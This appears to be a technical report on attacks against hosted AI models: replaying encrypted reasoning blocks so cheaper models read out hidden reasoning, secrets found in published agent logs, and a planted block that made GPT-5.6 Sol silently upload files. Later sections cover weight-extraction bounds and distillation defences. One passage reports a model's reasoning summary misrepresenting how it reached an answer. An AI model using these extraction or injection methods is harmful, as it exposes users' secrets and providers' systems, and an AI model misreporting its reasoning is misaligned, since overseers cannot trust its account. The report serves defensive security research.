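A valid tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it, but not that the block is back in its original conversation. Unless the provider checks that too, a client can save a genuine block and send it in a different conversation, which cryptographers call a replay.

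### From replay to readable text

In May, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that replays worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He could move an unaltered block to a different session, and even to a different account. He concluded that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers.

A server might accept a replayed block without the model using it. To test this, Green had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number in one session, then sent the block to a new session on another account. The number appeared in the new session's output, although nothing in the visible conversation mentioned it.

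Green couldn't turn this into a general way of reading blocks. When he told a model to think about a secret but keep it out of the answer, it mostly complied, even after a replay. He reported his findings to OpenAI, which said it couldn't reproduce them, and to Anthropic, which said it saw no security implications. Green still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

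In August Panfilov and colleagues published the missing step, which was to have a different model read the block. Providers train their best models heavily to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but their cheaper models often have weaker defences. The attack had four stages:

1. The attacker sends a problem to the strong model and keeps the encrypted block.
2. The attacker attaches the block to a request for a cheaper model from the same provider.
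3. The server checks the tag, decrypts the block and gives the text to the cheaper model as if it were that model's own earlier reasoning.
4. The cheaper model copies the text into its visible answer.

The server decrypts the reasoning, so the attacker doesn't need to break the encryption. Training the strong model to refuse doesn't prevent the attack either, because the attacker never asks that model to reveal anything.

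The attack depended on which models could read one another's blocks. In May, Green found Claude models more restrictive about this than OpenAI's, but by July all three large providers allowed much of this sharing between models.

| Provider | Which blocks a model could read in July 2026 | Model that read the blocks out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those of every Claude model tested, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
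| OpenAI | For GPT-5.6 models, one another's and those of earlier generations | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Those of every Gemini model tested | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

The exception for Fable 5 prevented Anthropic's weaker models from accessing its reasoning. The difficulty varied in other cases. One fixed prompt was enough for Haiku, while Luna required several prompts and repeated attempts.

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that Haiku could decode 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each for about $720, or roughly 7 cents a trace. An attacker who took blocks from other people's published logs wouldn't have to query the strong model, so monitoring that model's traffic wouldn't detect the attack.

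### How closely the recovered text matches

Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to check their results against, so they compared lengths. They gave each model 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and recorded how many reasoning tokens the API billed. They then decoded each block, sent the recovered text back to the original model as ordinary input, and recorded how many tokens the API counted.

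The median ratio of recovered tokens to billed reasoning tokens was 1.00 at all three providers. For example, recovering 7,900 tokens when the API bills 8,000 gives a ratio of 0.99. Between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of their original length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summary the provider showed the client.

The comparison is good at catching traces that stop early and decoders that summarise, but it can't prove that the words are right. A decoder could paraphrase a passage, or invent a calculation of about the same length, and the ratio would still be close to 1. The method also assumes that the billed counts are exact.

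The content of the recovered text is better evidence. Some decoded GPT-5 reasoning was barely grammatical, in a way that other researchers had already seen in OpenAI's hidden traces. A model inventing a plausible trace would probably have written something tidier. But measuring accuracy word by word requires the original trace, which a tester can get from a reference endpoint, a test copy of the service running a known model.

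### Secrets in public logs

Developers often publish records of their agents' sessions, usually so that others can reproduce or study the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. A language model then searched the decoded text and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials.

These totals include benchmark sessions, in which agents handled the passport and card details of invented people. In sessions from real users, the search found 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses, among other things. Of all blocks, 0.3% contained a leak, but because a session can contain many blocks, 4.9% of sessions had at least one.

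Many of the leaks resulted from attempts to remove secrets before publication. When a user asks an agent to remove secrets from a project, the model may list them in its hidden reasoning as items to remove. The user then checks the visible text, finds no secrets and publishes the session with the list still inside an encrypted block. The user can't inspect or edit the block, so the only safe course is to delete it.

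Of the 704 private items that came from genuine users' reasoning, 640 also appeared at least partly in the visible conversation. These are stronger evidence of accurate decoding than the matching lengths, since a decoder working from the block alone could hardly have guessed someone's API key. The other 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, and may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions or from text the user had since deleted.

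The same flaw also let attackers insert text into a conversation. Panfilov and colleagues had one model reason about an instruction to upload every PowerPoint file to an outside server, then placed the resulting reasoning block in an unrelated session with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked for a script to add a closing slide, the script also uploaded the presentation, with nothing in the visible conversation to warn the user.

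### The campaign against OpenAI

Attackers were already using the method when the paper appeared. In the campaign that OpenAI first observed in early July and disclosed on 30 September, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model transcribe it in another.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July, an average of four per user. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. A limit on individual accounts would probably not have caught users who each sent so few prompts.

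OpenAI called the method novel. The transcription step may have been new to the company, but Green had reported the underlying replays to it in May. The campaign began about a month after he published his post. The operators could have drawn on his work or found the flaw independently.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to elaborate, citing security. The account establishes that someone exploited the flaw on a large scale, but outsiders can't check who it was.

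Panfilov and colleagues found a different kind of clue about Moonshot when they began Kimi K3's reasoning with a short piece of decoded Opus 4.8 reasoning. The rest of Kimi K3's reasoning and its visible answer shifted towards Claude's style, and in some cases the answer was almost identical to Claude's. They saw no comparable effect in other models, such as Inkling. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it concerns Claude rather than OpenAI's models. Even if Kimi K3 did learn from Claude's text, the experiment can't show whether that text came from decoded blocks, ordinary answers or transcripts that other people had posted.

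### Tying each block to its origin

All the providers that Panfilov and colleagues contacted acknowledged the report, and by August the published attacks no longer worked. The main repair is to make the tag depend on where the block came from. The server computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the conversation before the block and uses it to calculate the tag. When the client sends the block back, the server recomputes the hash from the messages sent with it. If any of them have changed, the tag doesn't match. A provider can also include an account identifier and a model name in the calculation.

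| What the provider ties the block to | What this prevents | Who may have to change their software |
|---|---|---|
| The preceding conversation | Moving a block to a new conversation, or rewriting the messages before it | Developers who edit or shorten conversations |
| The account | Reading blocks from someone else's published log | People who resume a session from another account |
| A list of permitted models | Using a weaker model to read out a stronger model's reasoning | Developers who switch models partway through a task |

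Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* says the API checks that a block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. This check applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. Anyone testing those four models therefore needs to use both older and newer accounts.

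The change causes problems for developers who are not trying to copy the model. An agent that works for hours can fill the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Its software then replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. This changes the text before the remaining blocks, so the API no longer accepts them. Adding a reminder to an earlier message or changing the list of tools partway through has the same effect.

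In these cases Anthropic's API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the affected blocks. The conversation can then continue, but the model loses its earlier reasoning and may write many more tokens to make up for it. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap. It now offers its own compaction service and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, both in beta. Keeping conversations unchanged also lets the API reuse more of its cached work, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

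OpenAI has made a similar change. According to O'Shei, its API drops reasoning that follows an edited message, so a retest that looks only for an error would miss a block that the server has correctly dropped.

On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ties reasoning blocks to accounts. Accounts in the same organisation can still share blocks, but the API drops blocks from outside the organisation without returning an error. This protects people who publish transcripts without realising what the blocks contain. It also makes it harder for banned distillers to continue their old transcripts from new accounts. Xu reports that Anthropic has also stopped older models from reading newer models' reasoning.

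A provider could avoid these checks by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and giving the client only a random reference number, but that is unsuitable for customers who want no data retained. It could also delete the reasoning after each turn, but then the model can't use it in later turns.

### What binding cannot prevent

The model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, however well the provider protects the block in transit. An attacker can therefore stay in the original conversation, with the original account and model, and try to persuade the model to repeat that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can only be "semi-hidden". Providers have to rely on training the model to refuse and on filters that check its output.

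OpenAI's internal tests suggest that such defences can improve quickly. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models in the August paper, yet more than half of the attempts against it succeeded. The 0.2% figure covers only the attacks OpenAI tried, and an attacker who knows the defence may find others that work. OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools, because a model could leak reasoning there instead of in its answer.

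Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. Xu reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, so a developer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could lose up to ten of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so that repeated attempts cost attackers money. Legitimate customers are also charged when these safeguards block their requests by mistake. Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts.

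None of these measures hides how long a model thinks. Green gave a model a secret string of eight binary digits and asked it to do a short calculation if a given digit was 0 and a long one if it was 1. He ran ten trials for each digit. The visible answer was the same either way, but the size of the block, the token count and the response time differed. The method is far too slow for copying traces, though it may be fast enough to steal a short password from an application's hidden instructions.

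Hiding the trace also leaves honest users dependent on the summary, which can be misleading. Panfilov and colleagues decoded Opus 4.8's reasoning on a competition geometry problem and found that the model began by recalling the correct answer, 60, but the summary described a methodical solution using the law of cosines. They found many such mismatches, and suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models so that more people can check it.

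### Anthropic's estimate of the effect

Anthropic says its defences have sharply reduced the amount of reasoning that distillers obtain. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before, a fall of around 90% to 99%. Anthropic bases this estimate on "early evidence", and the range is wide: distillers could still be getting anywhere from 1% to 10% of the tokens they got before.

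The figure is an estimate of activity that attackers try to conceal. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as a fall in "suspected" extraction, which suggests that Anthropic compared the traffic it had identified as distillation before and after the changes. That comparison would miss any method that Anthropic's detectors don't recognise. If some distillers had switched to such a method, the measured fall would be larger than the real one.

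A large fall is still plausible, because the changes closed a route that researchers had shown to be cheap and reliable. Xu reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and urged other developers to adopt similar defences so that attackers don't move to a less protected model.

The 10-to-100-fold figure applies only to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't measure how much the defences have reduced copying that relies on visible answers or grades.

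## Measuring how much weight information an endpoint leaks

A provider that adds noise to its logits or removes a response field wants to know how much less an attacker can learn about the weights. A tester can run the attack on a reference endpoint, whose weights are known, and compare the extracted weights with the true ones. The comparison must allow for extracted weights that are equivalent to a layer's true weights but have very different values.

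### Error after alignment

An attacker might recover the toy output layer W, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), but with its two columns swapped. The copy is as good as the original, since swapping the two numbers in every internal vector gives the same logits. Yet the root-mean-square difference between the entries of the copy and the original is 1.22, which is worse than the 0.87 for a matrix of zeros.

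The tester therefore looks for the matrix A that brings the recovered layer W̃ as close as possible to W, and scores what is left:

error = min over A of ‖W̃ · A − W‖ / √(V · h)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, V is the vocabulary size and h is the hidden dimension. In the toy example, A swaps the columns back and the error is zero. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows the same effect on a simulated model with a hidden dimension of 64. After alignment, the recovered layer matched the original to about 15 decimal places, but the rotation needed was as large as one picked at random.

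Alignment can also make an extraction look more accurate than it is. A 2 × 2 matrix can turn any two independent rows into any other two, so an invented layer with rows (1, 2), (3, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 2) can be aligned to match the first two rows of W exactly. On the last two rows, the same alignment leaves an error of 0.95, barely better than the 1.00 for a guess of all zeros. Fitting A on some vocabulary rows and scoring it on others avoids this problem. Chen and Gong did this for the small story-writing model whose output layer they extracted, and the error on the held-out rows was between 0.0000004 and 0.0000012.

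The score also depends on which matrices the tester allows for A. An error of zero is a stronger result if A must be a rotation or reflection. The error is in the units of the weights, so it means little without a baseline, such as the score of a random matrix.

For the small ReLU networks that cryptographers attack, alignment means matching up neurons and rescaling them. This can fail even when the copy gives the same output as the original on every input. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that one can merge two identical neurons, or delete a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero, without any query revealing the change. The copy then has fewer neurons than the original, so some rows of the original's weight matrices have no match in the copy.

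### Agreement of outputs

The tester can avoid that problem by comparing answers instead of weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* calls a copy f̂ (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to the original f on a set of inputs S if

Pr[ |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ for x drawn from S

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, for example, the outputs must agree to within 0.001 on at least 99% of inputs that were not used in the attack.

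Sampling can't establish that δ is zero. If a copy agrees with the original on 10,000 random inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of such inputs, but an attacker or a customer may send unusual ones. A guarantee for every input has to come from the aligned weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) computes one by carrying the largest possible error forward through the layers. If a neuron has 100 inputs no larger than 1 and each recovered weight is off by at most a millionth, its sum is off by at most 0.0001, apart from any error in the bias. This error doesn't grow when it passes through the ReLU, but the next layer's weights can enlarge it.

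Small errors in early layers therefore matter a lot. The 2020 attack refines each layer before attacking the next, which cut the relative error in the weights from about one part in 33,000 to one part in 34 billion.

An output layer on its own produces no answers to compare, but a tester can still check it on new data. Every genuine logit vector z must lie in the space that the recovered columns span. If the columns of U are perpendicular, have length 1 and span that space, the misfit is

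‖z − U · Uᵀ · z‖ / ‖z‖

It should be close to zero for responses that the attack never used. This check doesn't require the true weights, so an attacker can run it too.

### The drop that marks a dimension

For the hidden dimension, the natural measure is the size of the drop in the singular values, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, of the collected responses:

estimated dimension = the i that makes λᵢ / λᵢ₊₁ largest

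The tester should record the ratio as well as i. The formula always returns a value for i, even for pure noise, so a large ratio is the evidence that the value is meaningful. Khilar added random noise to the simulated model's logits and measured both the ratio and the aligned error.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Drop after the 64th singular value | Aligned error of the recovered layer |
|---|---|---|
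| 0.0001 | 24,800-fold | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 2,490-fold | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 248-fold | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 24.6-fold | 0.003 |
| 1 | 2.56-fold | 0.036 |

The logits were roughly 1 in size, so the last row represents an endpoint whose answers are half noise, and the method still returned 64. A provider could add enough noise to ruin the recovered matrix, and most of its customers' log-probabilities, without hiding the dimension. Storing the weights less precisely doesn't hide it either. When Carlini and colleagues cut Llama-7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, the attack found the same dimension with the same number of queries.

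The count measures the number of directions the responses span, which can differ from the amount of information behind them. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve that spans two dimensions. In another of Khilar's simulations, the responses spanned 40 dimensions although only eight numbers determined each response. A separate estimate, based on how the responses spread out within small neighbourhoods, gave seven or eight. An attacker who compares the two figures learns something about the layer below the output layer that the singular values alone don't show.

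### Cost curves

An error figure is useful only when reported with the queries, tokens or dollars used to achieve it. A curve can plot the lowest error that any tested attack reaches against any of these quantities. Carlini and colleagues' comparison of six ways to recover logits shows why the curve should use the best result from several attacks.

| What the endpoint returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
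|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Compare four tokens with a reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top five log-probabilities | Solve equations for five tokens | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Top log-probability | Lower one token's bias by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text | Bisect one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Text | Bisect many tokens together | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Text | Bisect many together, with balanced biases | 3.7 | 18.0 |

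A tester who tried only the simplest text method would underestimate the leakage, because that method takes ten queries per logit to recover seven bits, while the best text method recovers 18 bits in fewer than four. The method in the second row needs only 0.2 queries per logit in theory, but in practice it needed more because its equations magnified rounding errors and the researchers had to repeat queries.

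An attack's measured efficiency also depends on whether it is counted in queries, tokens or dollars. Suppose each query generates m tokens, each with four useful log-probabilities, and the service adds seven tokens of overhead. The attack then needs 1/(4m) queries and (m + 8)/(4m) tokens per logit. Going from m = 1 to m = 10 cuts the queries tenfold, from 0.25 to 0.025, but the tokens only fivefold, from 2.25 to 0.45. A rate limit that counts requests would miss most of this attack's work. Dollar costs also depend on the price list, so they go out of date fastest.

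A single point on the curve reveals very little, because the curves have such different shapes:

- The hidden dimension appears all at once, when the number of full responses passes it.
- Bisection gains one bit of precision per query, so high precision costs little more than low precision.
- Averaging away noise gets steadily harder. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, prove that if an endpoint adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every logit, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below σ²/M from M repeats of one input. Each extra bit of precision therefore costs four times as many queries.
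- In deep ReLU networks, the first neurons can be cheap and the last ones ruinous, as Ito and colleagues found.

An endpoint that leaks no weight information at one attack budget may leak all of it at twice that budget. Attacks that progress quickly at first also sometimes stall.

### A limit from counting

No attack, however clever, can get more information out of an endpoint than the endpoint sends. Suppose a model has P parameters of b bits each, and that they are incompressible, meaning that every one of the 2^(Pb) possible settings is equally likely as far as the attacker knows. The attacker sees T returned tokens, each from a vocabulary of V. There are at most V^T different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads the attacker to one guess at the weights. To be able to identify every setting, the attacker needs at least as many sequences as settings:

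V^T ≥ 2^(Pb), and therefore T ≥ Pb / log₂V

For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, Pb is 1.12 trillion bits. Each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the attacker needs at least 66 billion tokens. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't lower this minimum, and accepting a one-in-a-million chance of success lowers it by only 20 bits, or little more than one token.

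The true requirement is probably far higher, because most words in an ordinary answer are predictable and the sampler's randomness is unrelated to the weights. If each token carried one bit about the weights, the attacker would need 1.12 trillion tokens.

An attacker could still collect 66 billion tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million, they would cost about $660,000, and a thousand parallel streams of 100 tokens a second would deliver them in under eight days. Nathan Lambert estimated that the traffic Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February was larger than that, though his estimate may include the attackers' own prompts. Nobody expects those companies to have Claude's weights, because no one knows how to compute them from the answers. The counting bound rules out exact recovery below a certain volume, but it doesn't show that recovery is feasible above it.

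The bound does not rule out attacks on several smaller targets, one of which is part of the model. The output layer of such a model has about 1.05 billion entries, and the same calculation gives a minimum of roughly a billion tokens to extract it. The text-only attack of 2024 would take nearly 4 billion queries of one token each, about four times that minimum.

The minimum number of tokens an attacker needs also falls if the attacker can partly predict the model's weights. If the provider made the model by adding 100 million new 16-bit numbers to a public model, the minimum is 94 million tokens. Carlini and colleagues' counting bound for logits shows how much such minimums depend on the attacker being unable to predict the values. If the logits in a single response are unrelated, recovering them at 18 bits of precision takes at least about three queries per logit, and their best text-only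 attack used 3.7. But a real model's logits are related, so an attacker who knows the relations needs far fewer queries.

The bound also doesn't apply to a copy that behaves like the original but has different weights. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an efficient algorithm can learn any model whose log-probabilities form an approximately low-rank matrix when arranged by context and continuation. Real language models seem to have this property. The algorithm needs logits, which most endpoints don't return, but ordinary training of a copy on the model's text output doesn't require them.

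### Richer answers

Each extra field adds bits to the answer, which lowers the minimum number of answers an attacker needs. The table assumes a hidden dimension of 8,192, 32-bit log-probabilities and an internal vector of 16-bit numbers.

| Returned at each position | Most bits it can carry | Minimum positions for 1.12 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen token | 17 | 66 billion |
| Chosen token and top 20 log-probabilities | 997 | 1.1 billion |
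| All logits, once the attacker knows the output layer | 131,072 | 8.5 million |

In the second row, each of the 20 entries contributes 17 bits for the token's identity and 32 for the number. The third row is smaller than 131,000 separate logits would suggest, because all of them are determined by 8,192 numbers. A full count would also include response times, token counts and anything else a client can observe.

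These are upper limits, and real answers stay well below them. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate what a top-20 list leaves open. If the listed tokens' probabilities add up to 0.82, the remaining 0.18 could belong to almost any of the other tokens. For a small model trained on mathematics problems, the unlisted share averaged 0.176. Raw logits for the same 20 tokens would reveal less than log-probabilities do, because the client could not work out the listed tokens' total probability, and the uncertainty would rise to 0.908.

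This limit applies only to a single response without logit bias, and it has little bearing on behavioural copying. In the same experiments, students trained on the model's written solutions gained 96% of its added mathematical ability, compared with 56% for students trained on full logits.

### From leakage scores to guarantees

A provider would like to measure how much each query leaks, add up the amounts and stop at a limit. Leakage can be measured in bits, but the number of bits is a poor guide to harm. *Quantifying (Hyper) Parameter Leakage in Machine Learning* (2019) measured how far an attack reduces uncertainty about a model's design, and assigned 0.372 bits to the number of parameters per layer. If a model's hidden dimension could plausibly be any of 32 values, revealing it leaks only five bits, yet OpenAI thought GPT-3.5's hidden dimension was worth keeping secret. The output layer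 contains billions of bits, but the researchers who extracted it could find no immediate use for it.

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, took their score from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting what answers reveal about any one training record. The provider divides its training data, trains a separate classifier on each part and has them vote on every query. An answer on which they agree depends little on any one part, so it scores low. The score is based on the chance that random noise of size σ, added to the vote counts, would change the winner. With two classes this is

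½ · erfc((n₁ − n₂) / 2σ)

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from zero. With 100 classifiers and σ = 20, a 90–10 vote gives 0.002 and a 55–45 vote gives 0.36.

In tests on image classifiers, attackers' scores rose up to seven times as fast as those of ordinary users. The system then made high scorers solve harder computational puzzles before they could read an answer. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) notes that the provider needs a model of how legitimate users behave. An attacker whose data resembles theirs should get similar scores. For a large language model, the provider would also have to train many separate models to hold the vote.

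A deeper difficulty is that the score concerns training data. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, prove that a differential-privacy guarantee doesn't even prevent a model from reproducing its training data, let alone protect its weights. The guarantee limits how much a record's presence in the training set changes the model's behaviour, but a model may reproduce a famous passage whether or not the set included one particular copy.

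They instead propose a guarantee called (l, b)-inextractability, which an endpoint meets if an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts, on average, to make it output any protected passage of l tokens. This definition covers verbatim training data, not weights, but it is a good model of what a guarantee for weights might look like.

The value of b comes from the passage that is easiest to extract. If the attacker's best chance of getting it in one attempt is 1 in 1,024, then b is 10. To estimate that chance, the tester feeds the passage through the model and notes the rank of each correct next token. A client who controls the sampling settings can limit the draw to the top r tokens and make them almost equally likely, so a correct token of rank r comes up at most about one time in r. If two tokens rank second and fourth and all the rest rank first, the chance is at most 1/8 and b is 3. If the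 attacker would accept any of M protected passages, b can fall by up to log₂M.

Even this guarantee depends partly on experiment, because it assumes that the best prompt is the text that originally came before the passage. Liu and colleagues supported this assumption, but did not prove it, by finding that extensively optimised prompts barely did better than the original text.

Nobody has a counterpart for weights, which would guarantee that no attacker can get the aligned error below some ε for less than a stated cost. Weights are harder to cover than a protected passage, which is a known target whose probability can be computed in one pass through the model. Weights never appear in an answer, and an attacker can combine answers in any way to infer them. Wang and colleagues' bound covers only the repetition of a single input, and they say that a lower bound on the queries needed for extraction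 as a whole remains an open problem. Khilar's simulation shows why the two differ, since the dimension could be recovered despite heavy noise without denoising individual responses.

### What a failed attack proves

The information an attacker recovers is a lower bound on what the endpoint leaks. A failed attack may have been badly implemented, stopped just short of a threshold, or been the wrong attack to use, so its failure doesn't establish an upper bound.

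Chen and Gong recently recovered the number added equally to every logit, which all earlier attacks had missed. A proof showed that exact arithmetic would keep this number hidden, but the server's rounding revealed it. The counting bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the server calculates and each query still gave their attack at most one token's worth of information.

The same caution applies to larger targets. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) says that the equation-solving attacks known in November 2026 do not work on its convolutional networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic. It also cites researchers who removed one of the usual restrictions, that the network must be fully connected, by adding electromagnetic measurements of the hardware.

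A true upper bound on leakage comes from an argument that covers every possible attack. Besides counting, the main argument is that some weights have no effect on any answer. In Khilar's simulated layer, the inputs used only 8 of 64 directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without changing any logit. No number of queries can recover those weights, though an attacker who only wants a working copy doesn't need them.

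For a 70-billion-parameter model, the lower and upper bounds on leakage are far apart. Published attacks recover about 1.5% of the weights, while the upper bound from counting output bits allows all of them to leak after 66 billion tokens. If three attacks fail to find the hidden dimension with 10 million queries each, a tester can name the attacks and report that they failed, but can't conclude that the endpoint doesn't leak its hidden dimension.

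## Measuring how well a copy can be trained

Bounds on weight leakage don't limit an attacker who trains a student model on the endpoint's answers. Testers measure this kind of copying by training student models themselves and evaluating them. The result depends heavily on what the student would have learned without the hosted model's answers and on how much effort testers assume an attacker will make.

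### Three students and a score

The standard experiment starts with three identical copies of one student model. The first gets no teacher data, the second trains on the teacher's ordinary answers, and the third trains on answers that a defence has altered. All three then take the same test. If S is a student's score, S₀ is the score of the student without teacher data and T is the undefended teacher's score, then

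share of the teacher's advantage gained = (S − S₀) / (T − S₀)

The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Test score | Share gained |
|---|---|---|
| Student without teacher data | 40 | 0% |
| Student trained on defended answers | 52 | 30% |
| Student trained on ordinary answers | 64 | 60% |
| Teacher | 80 | 100% |

The defence halves the student's gain, from 24 points to 12. The ratio of the two trained students' scores, 52/64 or 0.81, would make the defence look weak, because both scores include the 40 points the student could score anyway.

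The share can be negative if the teacher's answers make the student worse. A sensible attacker would discard those answers, so the practical gain is zero. The share is also unreliable when T and S₀ are close, because small errors in the scores produce large errors in the share.

### Paraphrasing and withholding

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defence settings. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, is an open model with 14 billion parameters, and it answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks. The student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang saved the teacher's answers once and applied each defence to that same set, so random variation in the teacher's answers could not cause differences between the students' scores.

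Three benchmarks measured the students' performance. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval+ has 164 programming tasks, and MT-Bench has 80 conversations that another model scores out of ten. The last column shows how much the defence lowered the teacher's own scores, averaged over the three benchmarks, as a measure of the harm to honest users.

| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Loss to honest users |
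|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | n/a |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
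| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing gave no useful protection, because a reworded solution still contains the method the student learns. It also harmed customers, because the paraphrasing model broke some of the code it rewrote and lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%. Deliberate errors harmed the teacher more than the student. With 30% wrong answers, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter, while the student lost 1.2 points.

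Removing the reasoning was the only defence with a large effect. It more than halved the student's mathematics score, to a level that Jiang says is well below what the student could do before any training. Its programming score was unaffected, perhaps because a finished program contains most of the reasoning behind it.

However, the same defence cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer, so the filter seems to have lost or garbled many of the answers as well. The student may therefore have scored lower because it was trained on broken answers, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of withholding the reasoning.

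Jiang measures each defence by the ratio of the defended student's score to the undefended student's. The results omit the untrained student's score, so they don't show what share of the teacher's advantage the student gained. The student already followed instructions well and may have had little left to learn. Most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. A score near 68% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, and the rise from 91.5% to 93.9% on HumanEval+ is a difference of four problems.

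### Spoiling the answers for a student

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, alters the teacher's choice of words as it writes. The provider keeps a small proxy student and estimates, for each possible next token, whether training on it would make the proxy worse at some task. The sampler then favours the harmful tokens:

new probability of v ∝ p(v)^(1/τ) · exp(λ · Δ(v))

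Here p(v) is the teacher's ordinary probability for token v, τ is the temperature, λ is the strength of the defence and Δ(v) is the estimated harm to a student from training on v. To find Δ(v), the provider first works out which direction to move the proxy's weights to make it worse at the task. It then makes two copies of the proxy, one with its weights moved slightly in that direction and one with them moved slightly in the opposite direction. If the worse copy gives v a higher probability than the better copy does, Δ(v) is positive, and training on v would tend to make a student worse at the task.

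Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second has an estimated harm of 5 while the first has none. At τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the defence changes the probabilities to about 0.48 and 0.52, so the harmful token becomes more likely than the first. If the original probabilities had been 0.95 and 0.05, the harmful token would only have risen to about 0.08. The defence therefore changes the probabilities most when they start close together.

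The altered text is often visibly odd. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows some solutions with irrelevant words at the starts of paragraphs and others that repeat a meaningless token until they reach the length limit. In the paper's tests on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% at a strength that lowered the teacher's by about 20 points. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) point out that detectable changes erode users' trust and reveal to an attacker that a defence is present.

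### The same defence against better attackers

Most evaluations of these defences assume that the attacker sends each prompt once and trains on whatever response it gets. Libon and colleagues propose that every evaluation instead state the attacker's interface profile, query budget (the number of calls) and data budget (the number of different prompts the attacker has).

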